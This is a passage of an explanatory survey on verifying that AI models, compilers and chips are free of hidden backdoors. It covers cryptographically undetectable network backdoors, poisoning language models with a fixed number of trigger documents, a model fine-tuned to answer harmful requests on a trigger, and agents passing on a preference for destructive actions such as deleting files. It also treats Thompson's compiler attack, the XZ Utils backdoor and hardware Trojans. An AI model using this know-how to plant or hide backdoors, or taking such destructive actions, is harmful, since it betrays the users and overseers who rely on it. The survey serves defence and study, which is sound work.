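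Suppose the layer turns 10,000 inputs into 100 outputs. The clean mean is 1,000,000, the backdoored mean is about 999,900, and the standard deviation is about 1,414. A threshold halfway between the means would flag about 51.4% of backdoored networks and 48.6% of clean ones, so it would be useless for judging a single network. But if a supplier had planted a fresh backdoor of this kind in each of 1,800 networks, their average would be about three standard errors below the clean mean. As with chips, an inspector can detect a shift across a large batch that is too small to detect in any one item.

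The backdoor is easier to detect when the layer compresses less. In the researchers' demonstration, the first layer turned a 784-pixel image into 256 numbers. By the same calculation, the shift is about 0.4 standard deviations, and the test would flag about 58% of backdoored networks and 42% of clean ones. The researchers leave a precise estimate of the distance for such sizes to later work.

They also measured the backdoor's strength, using single-layer networks with 100 inputs and 10 to 30 outputs. The planted list gave an output gap of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best list found by any of three search algorithms gave a gap of at least 0.03. This advantage is far larger than the theorem guarantees, but the planted list also fits the matrix far better than any list would by chance. The researchers acknowledge that such a backdoor is no longer statistically undetectable, but they think it plausible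 that no efficient test would find it.

### Three restrictions on the network

The theorem applies only to networks that meet three conditions:

- The first layer is a matrix of random normal numbers that reduces the number of values, and training leaves it unchanged.
- The rest of the network neither magnifies nor shrinks differences too much. If u and v are two possible outputs of the first layer and G is the rest of the network, there are positive constants α and β such that α|u − v| ≤ |G(u) − G(v)| ≤ β|u − v|.
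- The inputs are whole numbers in a limited range, as pixel values are.

The second condition is needed because an outsider might otherwise avoid the hard problem in the first layer by finding two inputs that the later layers merge. It excludes ordinary ReLU neurons, which merge all negative values, and any later layer that reduces the number of values, such as the last layer of a classifier with ten classes. The demonstration network therefore produced an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar pictures close together. A simple classifier using these embeddings identified types of clothing with about 89% accuracy, compared with at most 84% for a purely linear model, so networks of this type can be useful. But training normally adjusts the first layer too, so most networks in use don't meet the first condition.

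With this backdoor, a change to every pixel of the input produces almost no change in the output, whereas an ordinary trigger is a small change to the input that produces a large change in the output. In the demonstration, the network gave a picture of an ankle boot and a visibly altered version of it much closer embeddings than it gave two ordinary pictures of ankle boots. An attacker could use this to cause, for example, a false match in a system that compares embeddings to decide whether two files match. The theorem does not provide a way to make a network approve a loan or write insecure code. Bogdanov and colleagues list stronger forms of control as an open question.

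### Getting closer to ordinary networks

Two other results cover more familiar networks, but each changes the definition of a clean network. In 2024, Kalavasis and others extended the white-box results to a wider class of networks, including language models. According to Bogdanov and colleagues, the construction uses indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that no efficient algorithm can tell which of two programs of the same size and function was rewritten. Cryptographers think this is possible, but current versions are far too slow for practical use. The honest models in this result must also contain obfuscated circuits. A buyer could avoid this construction by refusing any model that contains such a circuit, and would lose little because ordinary training does not produce them.

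*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) describes how to add a backdoor to normally trained image classifiers, including vision transformers. The attacker slightly changes some of the weights in the final layers along a secret direction, then adds random noise to hide the change. The direction is sparse, involving only a few of the values entering each layer. The researchers prove that distinguishing the backdoored classifier from the original with only noise added is at least as hard as sparse PCA.

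The comparison with a noisy copy is necessary because nobody can say how likely ordinary training was to produce a particular set of weights. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the noisy copy counts as clean because it gives the same answers as the original, provided the original classifies its inputs confidently enough. A buyer with the original weights could subtract them from the weights they received and see that someone had added noise. The theorem implies that the buyer could not tell whether the noise hid anything, but unexplained noise might be reason enough to reject the model.

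In trials on three image collections, the backdoor worked on more than 93% of triggered images from CIFAR-10, the best known of the three. On average, the detection rates of three existing detectors, including Neural Cleanse, exceeded their false-positive rates by only 12 percentage points. The backdoored classifiers also lost between about 1.5 and 8 percentage points of accuracy. If a noisy copy matches the original's accuracy, measuring accuracy would efficiently distinguish it from a backdoored model that had lost eight points. The loss therefore suggests that the guarantee, which concerns very large networks, is looser at the sizes tested.

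### Recognising a trigger when it arrives

A defender who cannot find a backdoor in advance may still recognise a triggered input when someone uses it. Christiano and colleagues studied this task in the game described earlier, where an attacker alters a function so that its output changes on a random trigger. They proved that if an efficient method can learn a class of functions from examples, an efficient defender can recognise triggers for functions in that class.

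A simplified version of the argument shows why learning helps. The defender draws N ordinary inputs, records the suspect's answers to them, and trains a fresh function h on these examples. Since the clean function f and the suspect g differ on at most a fraction ε of ordinary inputs, the chance that any of the N examples shows a difference is at most Nε. If none does, h is exactly what the defender would have learned from f. Suppose such an h is wrong on a fraction δ of inputs. The trigger t is random and had no influence on h, so h(t) equals f(t) with probability at least 1 − δ. When it does, the suspect's answer g(t) differs from h(t), and the defender raises an alarm.

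With 10,000 examples, an ε of one in a million and a δ of 1%, the defender misses at most 2% of triggers. When the suspect is clean, the defender raises a false alarm on about 1% of inputs.

The argument fails if nobody can learn f from examples, because h would then do no better than guessing on a new input. Christiano and colleagues proved that, if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, an attacker who may choose any circuit of reasonable size can pick one for which no efficient defender can recognise the trigger.

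Most functions that people want from a neural network are learnable to some degree, since training produced the network. If a bank trained its own loan classifier on the suspect model's answers, the new classifier would have no signature check, and it might give a different answer from the suspect model on an application containing a signature. But the theorem does not guarantee a different answer, because such an application is not a random draw from ordinary applications. The method also works only when a triggered input arrives, so a buyer cannot use it to find out beforehand whether a model is clean.

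### Why poisoned labels cannot carry a secret rule

All the undetectable backdoors described above need an attacker who controls the weights, the random numbers or the choice of function. Many attackers can only add examples to someone else's training data. Kaneko proves that these attackers cannot install a trigger rule that only they can use if the rule enters training only through the labels of the examples.

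Let V be the attacker's rule, with V(x) = 1 if x is a trigger and 0 if it is not. The attacker draws inputs xᵢ at random, labels each with V(xᵢ), and trains a model on this sample S. Define h(x) as 1 if the trained model produces the payload on x, and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the installation works, so that the model misses at most a fraction ε₁ of triggers and misfires on at most a fraction ε₀ of other inputs. Then

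P[h(x) ≠ V(x)] ≤ ε₁·P[V(x) = 1] + ε₀·P[V(x) = 0] ≤ max(ε₀, ε₁).

So the attacker has learned V, meaning that it has obtained a good approximation, h, from labelled examples alone. A defender with a separate sample of the same size can run the same training procedure and get an equally good approximation. If no efficient method can learn V, the attacker's training will fail too.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers from 0 to 1,023. The secret rule multiplied each number by a secret weight, added up the results, and tested whether the remainder after division by 1,024 was at least 512. In the easy version, all but one weight was zero, so the rule depended on a single number in a secret position. In the hard version, all the weights were random. The attacker trained a model to produce the payload on triggers, and the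 defender trained one to classify inputs as triggers or non-triggers. The table gives their accuracy with 10,000 triggers; guessing would give 50%.

| Rule | Attacker's model | Defender's model |
|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86% to 94% | 85% to 93% |
| Sixteen secret weights | 50% to 51% | 48% to 51% |

Both rules were secret, but only the easy one worked as a backdoor, because the attacker's models could learn it. With the hard rule, they memorised many of their training examples, scoring 82% to 87% on them, but could not apply the rule to new inputs. Sixteen weights are too few for real cryptographic security, so the experiment shows that ordinary training fails to learn the hard rule, not that every efficient method would. Three published attacks, with triggers based on sentence structure, writing style or word statistics, gave the same pattern as the easy rule, with average accuracy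 of 79% to 90% for the attacker and 80% to 88% for the defender.

The result is of limited help to a defender because it assumes they already have a representative sample of correctly labeled inputs, including triggers. Investigators might be able to collect some triggers after an attack, but a buyer inspecting a model that has always behaved well has none. The result also concerns reconstructing the rule rather than detecting that a model has a backdoor.

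Kaneko tried to close the gap by using trigger inversion to propose likely triggers and the backdoored model to label them. The rule in this experiment required several secret strings to all appear in the text. With one or two strings, the defender needed no more examples than with true labels. With ten, most runs had not reached 95% accuracy after 10,000 examples. The defender learned the same way in both cases, so the difficulty was finding representative triggers.

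The proof also doesn't cover attackers who do more than supply labels, such as those who choose the training inputs to suit a secret key, edit the weights or control the random numbers.

### Which real systems the theorems cover

The table applies these results to situations that a buyer might face.

| Situation | What the theorems rule out | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| A supplier runs a classifier and the customer can only send inputs | Any efficient test that finds a signature trigger (Goldwasser and colleagues) | Inspection of the internals, if the supplier allows it |
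| A provider trains a network whose random first layer stays fixed | For the types described above, any reliable test of one network's weights (Goldwasser and colleagues; Bogdanov and colleagues) | Control over the random numbers |
| A stranger publishes a trained image classifier | An efficient test that tells a hidden sparse change from plain noise (Choudhary and colleagues) | Rejecting a model because of the noise |
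| A seller delivers an ordinary language model with its weights | Finding a cryptographic trigger by search | Recognising the part of the network that checks for the trigger |
| An outsider mislabels some of the training data | Nothing; the theorem favours the defender (Kaneko) | Reconstructing the rule from enough labelled triggers |

The entry for language models matters most to buyers at present and is the least settled. None of these theorems shows that a language model trained in the usual way could contain a backdoor that no efficient analysis of its weights would find. But no theorem rules this out, and current methods of analysing weights are too weak to answer the question by experiment.

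The white-box theorems show that a backdoored model looks like one that clean training might have produced, so they do not rule out detecting a backdoor by comparison with a trusted copy. If the customer knows exactly which model clean training should have produced, because the program, data and random numbers were fixed in advance, any difference in the weights is evidence of tampering, even if no one can work out what the difference does. The theorems are also less threatening for chips, because the layout file specifies every cell.

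## Checking how the system was made

To find out what an honest process would have produced, someone has to repeat the process or check it closely enough to be sure that nobody interfered. Software engineers have the most experience with this approach because recompiling a program costs far less than making a chip or training a large neural network.

### A backdoor that is in no source code

Reviewers usually read a program's source code and trust a compiler to translate it faithfully into machine code, which is much harder to read. Thompson (1984) explained in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how machine code can contain a backdoor even when the source is clean and the reviewer compiles it personally.

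Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, added two pieces of code to a compiler for the C language. The first recognised the source of the Unix login program and compiled it so that it accepted a password Thompson had chosen as well as the user's own. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this code. The second piece recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the compiled version.

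The compiler is written in C, so programmers compile each new version with the existing one. Thompson compiled the altered source once, installed the result as the official compiler, and deleted both pieces from the source. After that, anyone who compiled the clean source got a compiler with the backdoor, because the installed compiler put it back. The login program stayed compromised "with no trace in source anywhere".

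Thompson concluded that no amount of checking source code protects a user from untrusted code, and that the same trick would work in an assembler or a processor's microcode. Outside the laboratory, the virus Win32.Induc, discovered in 2009, altered compilers for the Delphi language so that they infected every program they compiled (Wheeler, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, 2009).

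### Compiling twice with a second compiler

Wheeler's dissertation develops a test for Thompson's attack that Henry Spencer had outlined in a short message in 1998. Suppose an inspector has a suspect compiler A, as machine code, and its published source s. The supplier claims to have produced A by compiling s with an identical copy of A. The inspector also needs a second compiler T for the same language, preferably from an unrelated organisation. The procedure has four steps:

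1. Compile s with A and check that the result is identical to A. A corrupted compiler can pass this check too, but a failure reveals that the inspector has the wrong source or settings.
2. Compile s with T, and call the result B. Its instructions will differ from A's, because two compilers rarely translate a program in the same way.
3. Compile s with B, and call the result C.
4. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

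If A contains no hidden code, A and B are two translations of the same source, so they should do the same thing when they run. Given s as input, A produces a copy of A, so B must also produce a copy of A. If A contains Thompson's code, C will lack it, because A played no part in making B or C, and the comparison will fail.

Wheeler proved formally that a match means A corresponds to its source, under certain assumptions. The compiler that s describes must be deterministic, always giving the same output for the same input. T must translate s correctly. Neither T, the computer that runs the test, nor the program that compares the files may contain a backdoor that affects these compilations or their comparison. T can be slow, and can even contain a backdoor aimed at something else. To pass the test, an attacker would have to plant matching backdoors in A and T, and the inspector can make this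 harder by repeating the procedure with other compilers.

A match does not show that the source is free of backdoors, so somebody still has to read it. An attacker can also add malicious code to a version of the source that nobody inspects, then remove it from the next. A compiler built from the bad version can then carry the backdoor into later ones. Wheeler recommends repeating the test on every release before anyone compiles anything with it.

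### Wheeler's results

Wheeler first tried the method on tcc, a small C compiler, with the much larger GCC as the second compiler. The files did not match, for two reasons. A bug made tcc mishandle certain small numbers. It also stored some 10-byte numbers in 12-byte spaces without setting the last two bytes, which then held whatever was already in memory. After Wheeler corrected both faults, the files were identical.

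The next test used two small compilers for a dialect of Lisp. Another researcher had written them to demonstrate Thompson's attack. One was clean and the other was corrupted, but both could reproduce themselves from the clean source. Wheeler's procedure reproduced the clean compiler exactly but not the corrupted one. The differences included code for detecting a login program, and no compiler should contain such code.

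To show that the method worked at an industrial scale, Wheeler applied it to GCC's C compiler, using a compiler from Intel as T. This took much longer. The build process recorded the name of the folder it ran in, so both builds had to use the same name. It also copied one library from an earlier stage instead of recompiling it, contrary to its documentation. The files matched once Wheeler dealt with these problems.

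In tests of compilers that had not been tampered with, every mismatch had an innocent cause. A failed comparison is therefore a reason to investigate, which can take a lot of work, and not proof of an attack.

### Reproducible builds

Wheeler had to build a fresh copy of GCC for the last test because an earlier attempt to check the copy supplied with Fedora, a version of Linux, had failed. Fedora had not recorded enough information to recreate its copy. British inspectors of Huawei's network equipment had similar trouble. A build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source with the same tools gets exactly the same file. The usual obstacles are small details that vary between computers, such as the date, the folder name or the order in which the system lists files. Volunteers at Debian, another version of Linux, have worked since 2013 to remove these obstacles from thousands of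 packages.

Most users don't compile their own software, but they can benefit if several independent organisations do so and publish a hash of the result. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if any part of a file changes. If the hash of the supplier's file differs from the published ones, either someone has tampered with the file or the build is not fully reproducible. Comparing hashes can expose attacks like the one on the software company SolarWinds, discovered in 2020. In that attack, malware on a build server replaced a source file during compilation and left the company's stored source unchanged.

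Agreement between builders means less if they all use the same compiler, since a corrupted compiler would give each of them the same corrupted file. They could test the compiler by Wheeler's method, or avoid relying on any existing compiler. The second option, called bootstrapping, starts from a program so small that a person can check every byte. In 2023, the GNU Guix project announced that it could build its software from a program of 357 bytes, which turns typed digits into machine code. This program builds a slightly more capable one, and the chain continues through a simple assembler and basic C compilers to GCC.

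A careful reader could check 357 bytes in an afternoon. But someone also has to read the source of every tool in the chain, and the chain still depends on the operating system and processor that run the first program.

### The XZ Utils backdoor

Reproducible builds and bootstrapping both assume that people compile the same source that reviewers have read. In 2024, an attacker exploited a difference between the compiled and reviewed source of XZ Utils, a set of compression tools that most Linux systems include. The attacker, who used the name Jia Tan, had contributed to the project since 2021 and become a maintainer with the authority to publish releases.

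Jia Tan hid the backdoor, in scrambled form, in the project's public source repository, inside two files that looked like test data for the decompression program, one of them supposedly damaged. The files did nothing without a build script that extracted the backdoor. Jia Tan put that script only in the release archives, the packages that Linux distributions download and compile. The script installed the backdoor only when it was building a Debian-style or Red Hat-style package for a common type of processor.

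Once installed, the backdoor let the holder of a secret key run commands through the system's remote-login program. The commands needed a valid signature from that key, so, as with the cryptographic trigger described earlier, no tester could have found the trigger by trying inputs. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, discovered the backdoor in March 2024 because logins on a test machine were taking about half a second longer than they should. By then it had reached test versions of several distributions, but few stable ones.

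Reviewers who read every line of source in the repository would not have seen the extraction script. Comparing the release archive with the repository would have revealed it, but among many harmless differences, because archives normally contain automatically generated files that the repository lacks. The script was a modified copy of a standard file from another project. Comparing each extra file with a copy obtained or regenerated from its proper origin would have isolated the lines Jia Tan had added.

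A similar comparison had worked before. Wheeler describes a 2003 attempt to add two malicious lines, disguised as a typing error, to Linux. The project's change-tracking software immediately showed a discrepancy, and developers then recognised the attack.

Such checks expose changes that bypass the official record, but an attacker with a maintainer's authority can also change the record. Jia Tan added a stray full stop to a file in the repository, which disabled a security feature by making its test always fail, and nobody noticed until after Freund's discovery. Reproducible builds would not have helped either if all the builders had started from the same release archive.

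### Dividing a chip between two factories

A customer cannot cheaply manufacture a chip a second time to check it, but can limit how much of the design each factory receives. In split manufacturing, an advanced factory that the customer does not trust makes the transistors and the lowest layers of wiring. A second factory, which the customer trusts, adds the upper layers. It can use older equipment because the upper wires are wider.

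The comparator Trojan has to connect to the message, the key and the output. The first factory sees hundreds of thousands of gates with many connections missing, so it should struggle to work out which gates handle the key. However, design software tends to place connected gates close together. In 2013, Rajendran, Sinanoglu and Karri used this and similar regularities to correctly guess 96% of the missing connections in a set of benchmark circuits. Designers can move gates around to mislead an attacker, but this lengthens the wires, which makes the chip slower and larger.

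The first factory can also do damage without guessing the connections. It can weaken transistors so that the chip fails early, or alter a block it recognises from its shape, such as a memory. The second factory receives the partly finished chips and the design of the upper wiring, so it can work out the whole circuit. It could disconnect a security check or join two wires that should be separate, though adding transistors would be hard. Split manufacturing therefore reduces how much of the production the customer must trust, but the second factory still has to be honest. Split manufacturing also gives no protection against a Trojan already in the design.

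### Re-running parts of a training run

Training a large neural network is too expensive for most buyers to repeat in full. With a method called Proof-of-Learning, they can instead ask the trainer to save checkpoints (copies of the weights and other settings) at intervals during training, then repeat a few of the stretches between them. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers later found ways to forge these records for less than the cost of honest training, so newer versions of the method add safeguards.

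In their version, the trainer and the verifier first agree on the data, the network and the training procedure. During training, the trainer regularly publishes a hash that covers all recent checkpoints, which makes it impossible to change them later without detection. A random draw then selects the stretches to check. The draw uses random numbers that did not exist when the trainer published the hash, so the trainer could not have prepared only those stretches. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each one, trains on the same examples in the same order, and calculates

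(distance between the repeated and the claimed final weights) / (distance the weights moved during the stretch).

An honest stretch gives a ratio close to zero. If a share s of the stretches is false and the verifier checks k of them, the chance of catching at least one is about

1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

A trainer who skipped half the work would have about a 97% chance of failing at least one of five random checks. But someone planting a backdoor may need to falsify very little. If one stretch of training in 1,000 is false, 100 checks have only about a 10% chance of including it. Random testing of a finished system has the same limitation, but here a verifier able to repeat every stretch would overcome it.

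Nguyen and colleagues also tried to detect false training from summary statistics, such as the average size of the adjustment at each step. This worked for crude tampering that affected every step, but it did not distinguish honest runs from invented ones that reused genuine statistics. Only repeating stretches of the training could expose the invented runs.

### Arithmetic that does not repeat exactly

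The ratio for an honest stretch is usually not exactly zero, because computers round their results. Suppose a computer keeps four significant digits and has to add 10,000, 4 and 4. If it adds from left to right, 10,000 plus 4 rounds to 10,000, and adding the second 4 gives 10,000 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 10,008, which rounds to 10,010. *DiFR* (2025), a paper on verifying the answers of language models, explains that the order of addition can depend on the type of processor, the software version and how many requests the system is handling at once. *Hawkeye* (2026) notes that a different schedule can change the result even on the same hardware.

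Trainers can prevent much of this variation. *DiFR* describes software that always adds numbers in the same order, which gives identical results as long as the model, the program and the type of processor stay the same. A verifier can then check that the results match exactly. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) reports that Google DeepMind used fully deterministic infrastructure to train its Gemini 1 models, so this is possible even in very large projects.

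If the trainer and the verifier use different processors, the verifier has to accept small differences in the results, and an attacker may be able to hide a change within them. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how large these differences are without tampering by running the same training on ten processors and comparing the gradients, which are the adjustments that training calculates for the weights at each step. They used the results to set a limit for each percentile of the differences, because a single overall distance could miss a large change to a few numbers, which might be enough for a backdoor. They compared gradients because later operations, such as capping large adjustments, can shrink a discrepancy before it reaches the weights.

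The method rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest stretches of training when the training setup stayed the same, and at most 1.1% when details such as the dataset or processor changed. It caught every attempt to skip data, use outdated gradients, lower the precision or tamper with the input. Su and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker who knew the limits and pushed the gradients towards a chosen behaviour as far as those limits allowed. The attacker never changed the model's behaviour as intended. Three earlier methods, including Proof-of-Learning, each failed in at least one setting.

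The checks added 14.3% to the computation required, not counting the initial measurements. Su and colleagues do not claim to detect every departure from the agreed training. They exclude attacks on the optimiser's state, the information that the training program carries from one step to the next. They also check only a random part of the training, and rely on the trainer paying a deposit large enough to make cheating unprofitable. The deposit may deter a company that wants to save money, but a government that wanted a backdoor in a rival's systems might be willing to lose any realistic sum.

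### Training verification in 2026

Neither study verified the training of a large language model from the beginning. Nguyen and colleagues used networks with 100,000 to 500,000 parameters, and a model with 8 billion parameters is at least 16,000 times larger. Their full method took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much computation as repeating the training once, mainly because the verifier trained a separate model for comparison. Su and colleagues included the language model Qwen3, but verified only post-training, the stage that adapts an existing model, so their check would not cover a backdoor already in the starting model.

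A trainer could supply a short cryptographic proof that every step of training followed the agreed program, and the buyer could check it without repeating any training. Producing the proof is slow. In 2024, Abbaszadeh and colleagues reported about 15 minutes of computation per training step for an image classifier with 10 million parameters. At that rate, the proof for a run of 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. Su and colleagues still describe such proofs as computationally demanding and difficult to use for large models. They consider secure processors, which certify the program they run, more efficient, but note that researchers have found ways to attack AI systems that use them.

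The record has to cover the random numbers, which a dishonest trainer could manipulate, and it has to continue after training ends. Microsoft has warned, according to Help Net Security, that an intruder with access to a company's account, development system or storage could edit the weights of a model the company trained itself. Publishing a hash of the final weights, and checking the weights against it before use, would expose such an edit.

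### Honest training on poisoned data

A perfect record of training shows that the trainer used the agreed data, but that data may contain a backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, investigated how much of the data an attacker has to control. Earlier researchers had expressed this amount as a percentage, which suggested that large models would be harder to poison because they train on more text.

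Researchers trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and included poisoned documents in the training data. Each poisoned document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then several hundred random tokens, to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training data.

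In later stages of training, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share of the data. In one test, Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a version of Llama-3.1-8B to answer harmful requests only when they included a trigger. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

A poisoned share of 0.00016% of the training text is about 1.6 parts in a million. If clean and poisoned documents have the same average length, an inspector would need to sample about 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of seeing a poisoned one. A program could easily remove pages of gibberish, but a payload such as slightly insecure code would be much harder to notice. Souly and colleagues also mention Bouaziz and others, who taught a model to respond to particular prompts that never appeared in its training data.

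The results do not show that 250 documents would compromise a finished commercial model. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a raw language model into an assistant, and further training on clean text gradually weakened one of them. They also tested only backdoors that trigger simple behaviour, and more complicated behaviour might need more examples.

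### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Even if inspectors could read all the data, they might not recognise what a model would learn from it. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated an effect called subliminal learning in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) re-examines it. Researchers instruct one language model, the teacher, to love cats and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard any output that contains anything except numbers, and train a second model, the student, on the remaining lists without giving it the instruction. The student becomes more likely to answer "cat" when asked for its favourite animal.

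*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) adds that the student and teacher must start from the same initial weights. This is plausibly because, in such closely related models, adjusting the student to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves it towards the teacher's other preferences.

The effect also occurs with text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) trained students on a biased teacher's accurate paraphrases of other texts. The students' preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts had nothing to do with dolphins, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted the preference. Removing the visible signs of a trait from the training data may not stop students from learning it. *A balloon effect* (2026) altered a teacher's number lists until one measurable trace of its preference had almost disappeared, and found no detectable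 reduction in what the student learned.

These results resemble Thompson's attack because a property passes from one generation to the next without appearing in anything a reviewer would read, but the copying is less reliable. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that traits fade slowly over a series of models, each trained on the previous one's output. Nief and colleagues found that the effect disappeared when they trained all of the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a method that uses less computation by training only a small set of added weights. They consider the effect a fragile side effect of LoRA. Cloud and colleagues had also found the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

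The effect also depended on the instruction at the start of the conversation. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student trained under the instruction "You are ChatGPT, created by OpenAI". It mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers under that same instruction, but in 0.9% when the instruction named a different model. The instruction acted much like a trigger, although nobody had designed it as one.

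There is less evidence that a planted trigger can pass from teacher to student in this way. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) describes teachers that preferred destructive actions, such as deleting files, and passed this preference on to their students even after a language model had checked the training data. Other teachers acted destructively mainly after a trigger phrase, in 18% to 64% of trials, but their students did not inherit the behaviour. The researchers caution that only half of these teachers' training examples contained destructive actions, so the training may have been too weak for the trait to pass on.

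*You Didn't Have to Say it Like That* suggests recording which model generated each part of the training data and testing that model for unwanted traits. The record for a new model would then include the models that generated its data, and the models that generated theirs, much as the record for a compiler includes the earlier compilers that produced it. Testing those earlier models would involve all the difficulties of testing the new one.

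Some hidden behaviour leaves no record of interference because nobody planted it. If CrowdStrike is right that DeepSeek-R1's insecure code was a side effect of training for political conformity, verifying every step of that training would have confirmed that the developer did what it intended, but the model would still have written worse code for customers in Tibet.

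## Disabling a hidden function without finding it

A buyer who can't tell whether a system contains a backdoor may still be able to stop one from working. The trigger has to reach the backdoor in a form it responds to, and the payload has to affect something outside the system. Preventing either doesn't require knowing where the backdoor is.

### Disrupting triggers in a chip

In *Silencing Hardware Backdoors* (2011), Waksman and Sethumadhavan applied this idea to chips whose circuit blocks come from untrusted designers. They argued that a digital trigger must depend on elapsed time, on a particular value or on a sequence of events, and they proposed a countermeasure for each.

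Regular power resets can stop a hidden timer from triggering a Trojan. Before the chip goes into use, engineers run each block for at least as long as the planned interval between resets. A timer short enough to finish within the interval would go off during this trial, and a longer one would never finish, because each reset clears its count. The 48-bit counter described earlier takes more than three days to finish, so a daily reset would be enough to stop it. Resets would also extend the bounded proofs described earlier, because if no input sequence can cause the forbidden behaviour within k cycles of a reset, a chip that resets every k cycles will never show that behaviour. The chip has to save its work before each reset and restore it afterwards, and a Trojan that could hide its count in the saved data would keep counting after the reset.

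Scrambling protects against hidden functions triggered by particular values. Suppose a block from an outside supplier stores 64-bit words. A small trusted circuit combines each word x with a random number r using XOR (written ⊕), which flips the bits of x wherever r has a 1. The untrusted block stores x ⊕ r, and the trusted circuit XORs that with r to recover x. Whatever word an attacker sends, the block receives a random one, which matches the trigger with probability 2⁻⁶⁴. At a billion words a second, the chance of an accidental match in a year is about 0.17%.

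The random number has to change often. If it stayed the same for two successive words, then

(x₁ ⊕ r) ⊕ (x₂ ⊕ r) = x₁ ⊕ x₂,

so the difference between the words would get through unchanged, and an attacker could use that difference as the trigger.

Storage is an easy case because the block doesn't need to calculate with the data. A block that does calculate with its inputs needs scrambling that can be undone afterward. For example, a multiplier could receive 3x and 5y instead of x and y, and a trusted circuit could divide the result by 15. Standard ciphers don't allow this, because nobody can easily convert the encryption of a scrambled message into the encryption of the original. The comparator chip's encryption block would therefore still have to receive the real message, including the trigger.

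Some information can't be scrambled. For example, each request to a memory controller must be identifiable as a read or a write, so an attacker could use a long pattern of reads and writes as a trigger. The chip can disrupt the pattern by shuffling requests that don't depend on one another, or by adding dummy requests. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible patterns of 32 reads and 32 writes, so a random order is very unlikely to match the attacker's.

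Waksman and Sethumadhavan estimated an average slowdown of less than 1% on a standard set of processor benchmarks, which is small for a defence that needs no clean copy and no search. But the defence covers only digital triggers added during design. The capacitor trigger described earlier is analogue, and the radio antenna might transmit all the time without a trigger. The circuits that scramble and reset must also be clean, so a dishonest foundry could defeat the scheme by altering them.

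### Voting among chips

Another approach is to check the chip's outputs instead of trying to block the trigger. A customer can have two foundries make chips with the same function, run both on every input, and stop the system if their outputs differ. With three chips, a trusted circuit can output the majority answer, so the system keeps working when one chip gives a wrong answer or none.

This works only if the chips don't share a Trojan. Sending the same design to three foundries gives no protection against a dishonest designer, so each chip would need its own design as well. The foundries must also not collude. In *Verifiable ASICs*, Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2015) regarded collusion as a distinct possibility. They counted only 13 top-end foundries, in five countries, and expected just four to be able to make the next generation of chips.

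Voting also makes leaks more likely. Suppose each of three foundries has an independent 5% chance of being dishonest. At least two must be dishonest to win a vote, and the chance of that is about 0.7%. But if every chip holds the secret key, one dishonest foundry is enough to leak it, and the chance of having at least one is about 14%. A customer worried mainly about wrong outputs gains a lot from voting, while a customer worried mainly about the key would be better off with a single chip.

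### Making a chip prove its answers

Wahby and colleagues wanted to avoid relying on several foundries. They designed Zebra, a system in which an untrusted modern chip does the work and sends a slower, trusted chip a proof that each answer is correct. The trusted chip could come from an old but reliable foundry. It rejects wrong answers whatever their cause, so the customer doesn't need to guess what might trigger a hidden function.

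The calculation must consist of layers of additions and multiplications, with numbers that wrap around at a large prime. The untrusted chip first reports an output. The trusted chip then sends it a series of unpredictable challenges, which reduce checking that output to checking the previous layer, then the layer before that, until they reach the inputs, which the trusted chip can check itself.

Random questions work because different polynomials rarely agree. Suppose the right answer to a question is the polynomial x² + 1 and the untrusted chip claims x² + x. The two are equal only when x is 1. If the trusted chip picks x at random from about 2⁶¹ possible values, the false claim has one chance in 2⁶¹ of passing. With d layers of G gates, |y| outputs and a prime p, the chance of accepting a wrong answer is less than

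(log|y| + 5d·log G) / p,

where the logarithms are to base 2 and log|y| is rounded up. For 20 layers of 1,024 gates, 1,024 outputs and a prime near 2⁶¹, this is about 4 × 10⁻¹⁶. The bound holds however the chip cheats and however much computing power it has, so an adaptive attacker gains nothing by studying the method.

In earlier systems of this kind, producing a proof took at least 100,000 times as much work as the calculation itself, and usually more than ten million times. To address this, Wahby and colleagues chose an unusually efficient protocol and exploited the gap between old and new factories. They cite India, whose own factories were then 25 years behind the most advanced ones and about 100 million times worse, measured by chip area multiplied by energy use.

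Zebra beat running everything on the trusted chip when the two factories' technology was more than a decade apart and the calculation could naturally be written as tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. It was two to three times better for large number-theoretic transforms, which are common in cryptography, and about twice as good for several hundred parallel elliptic-curve multiplications. It was still far less efficient than trusting the modern chip. The method is poorly suited to calculations that compare numbers or work on individual bits, which rules out many ordinary ciphers.

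The trusted chip also needs data prepared in advance and delivered to the operator on a hard drive from time to time. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017) counts the resources used to prepare this data as well as those used by the two chips.

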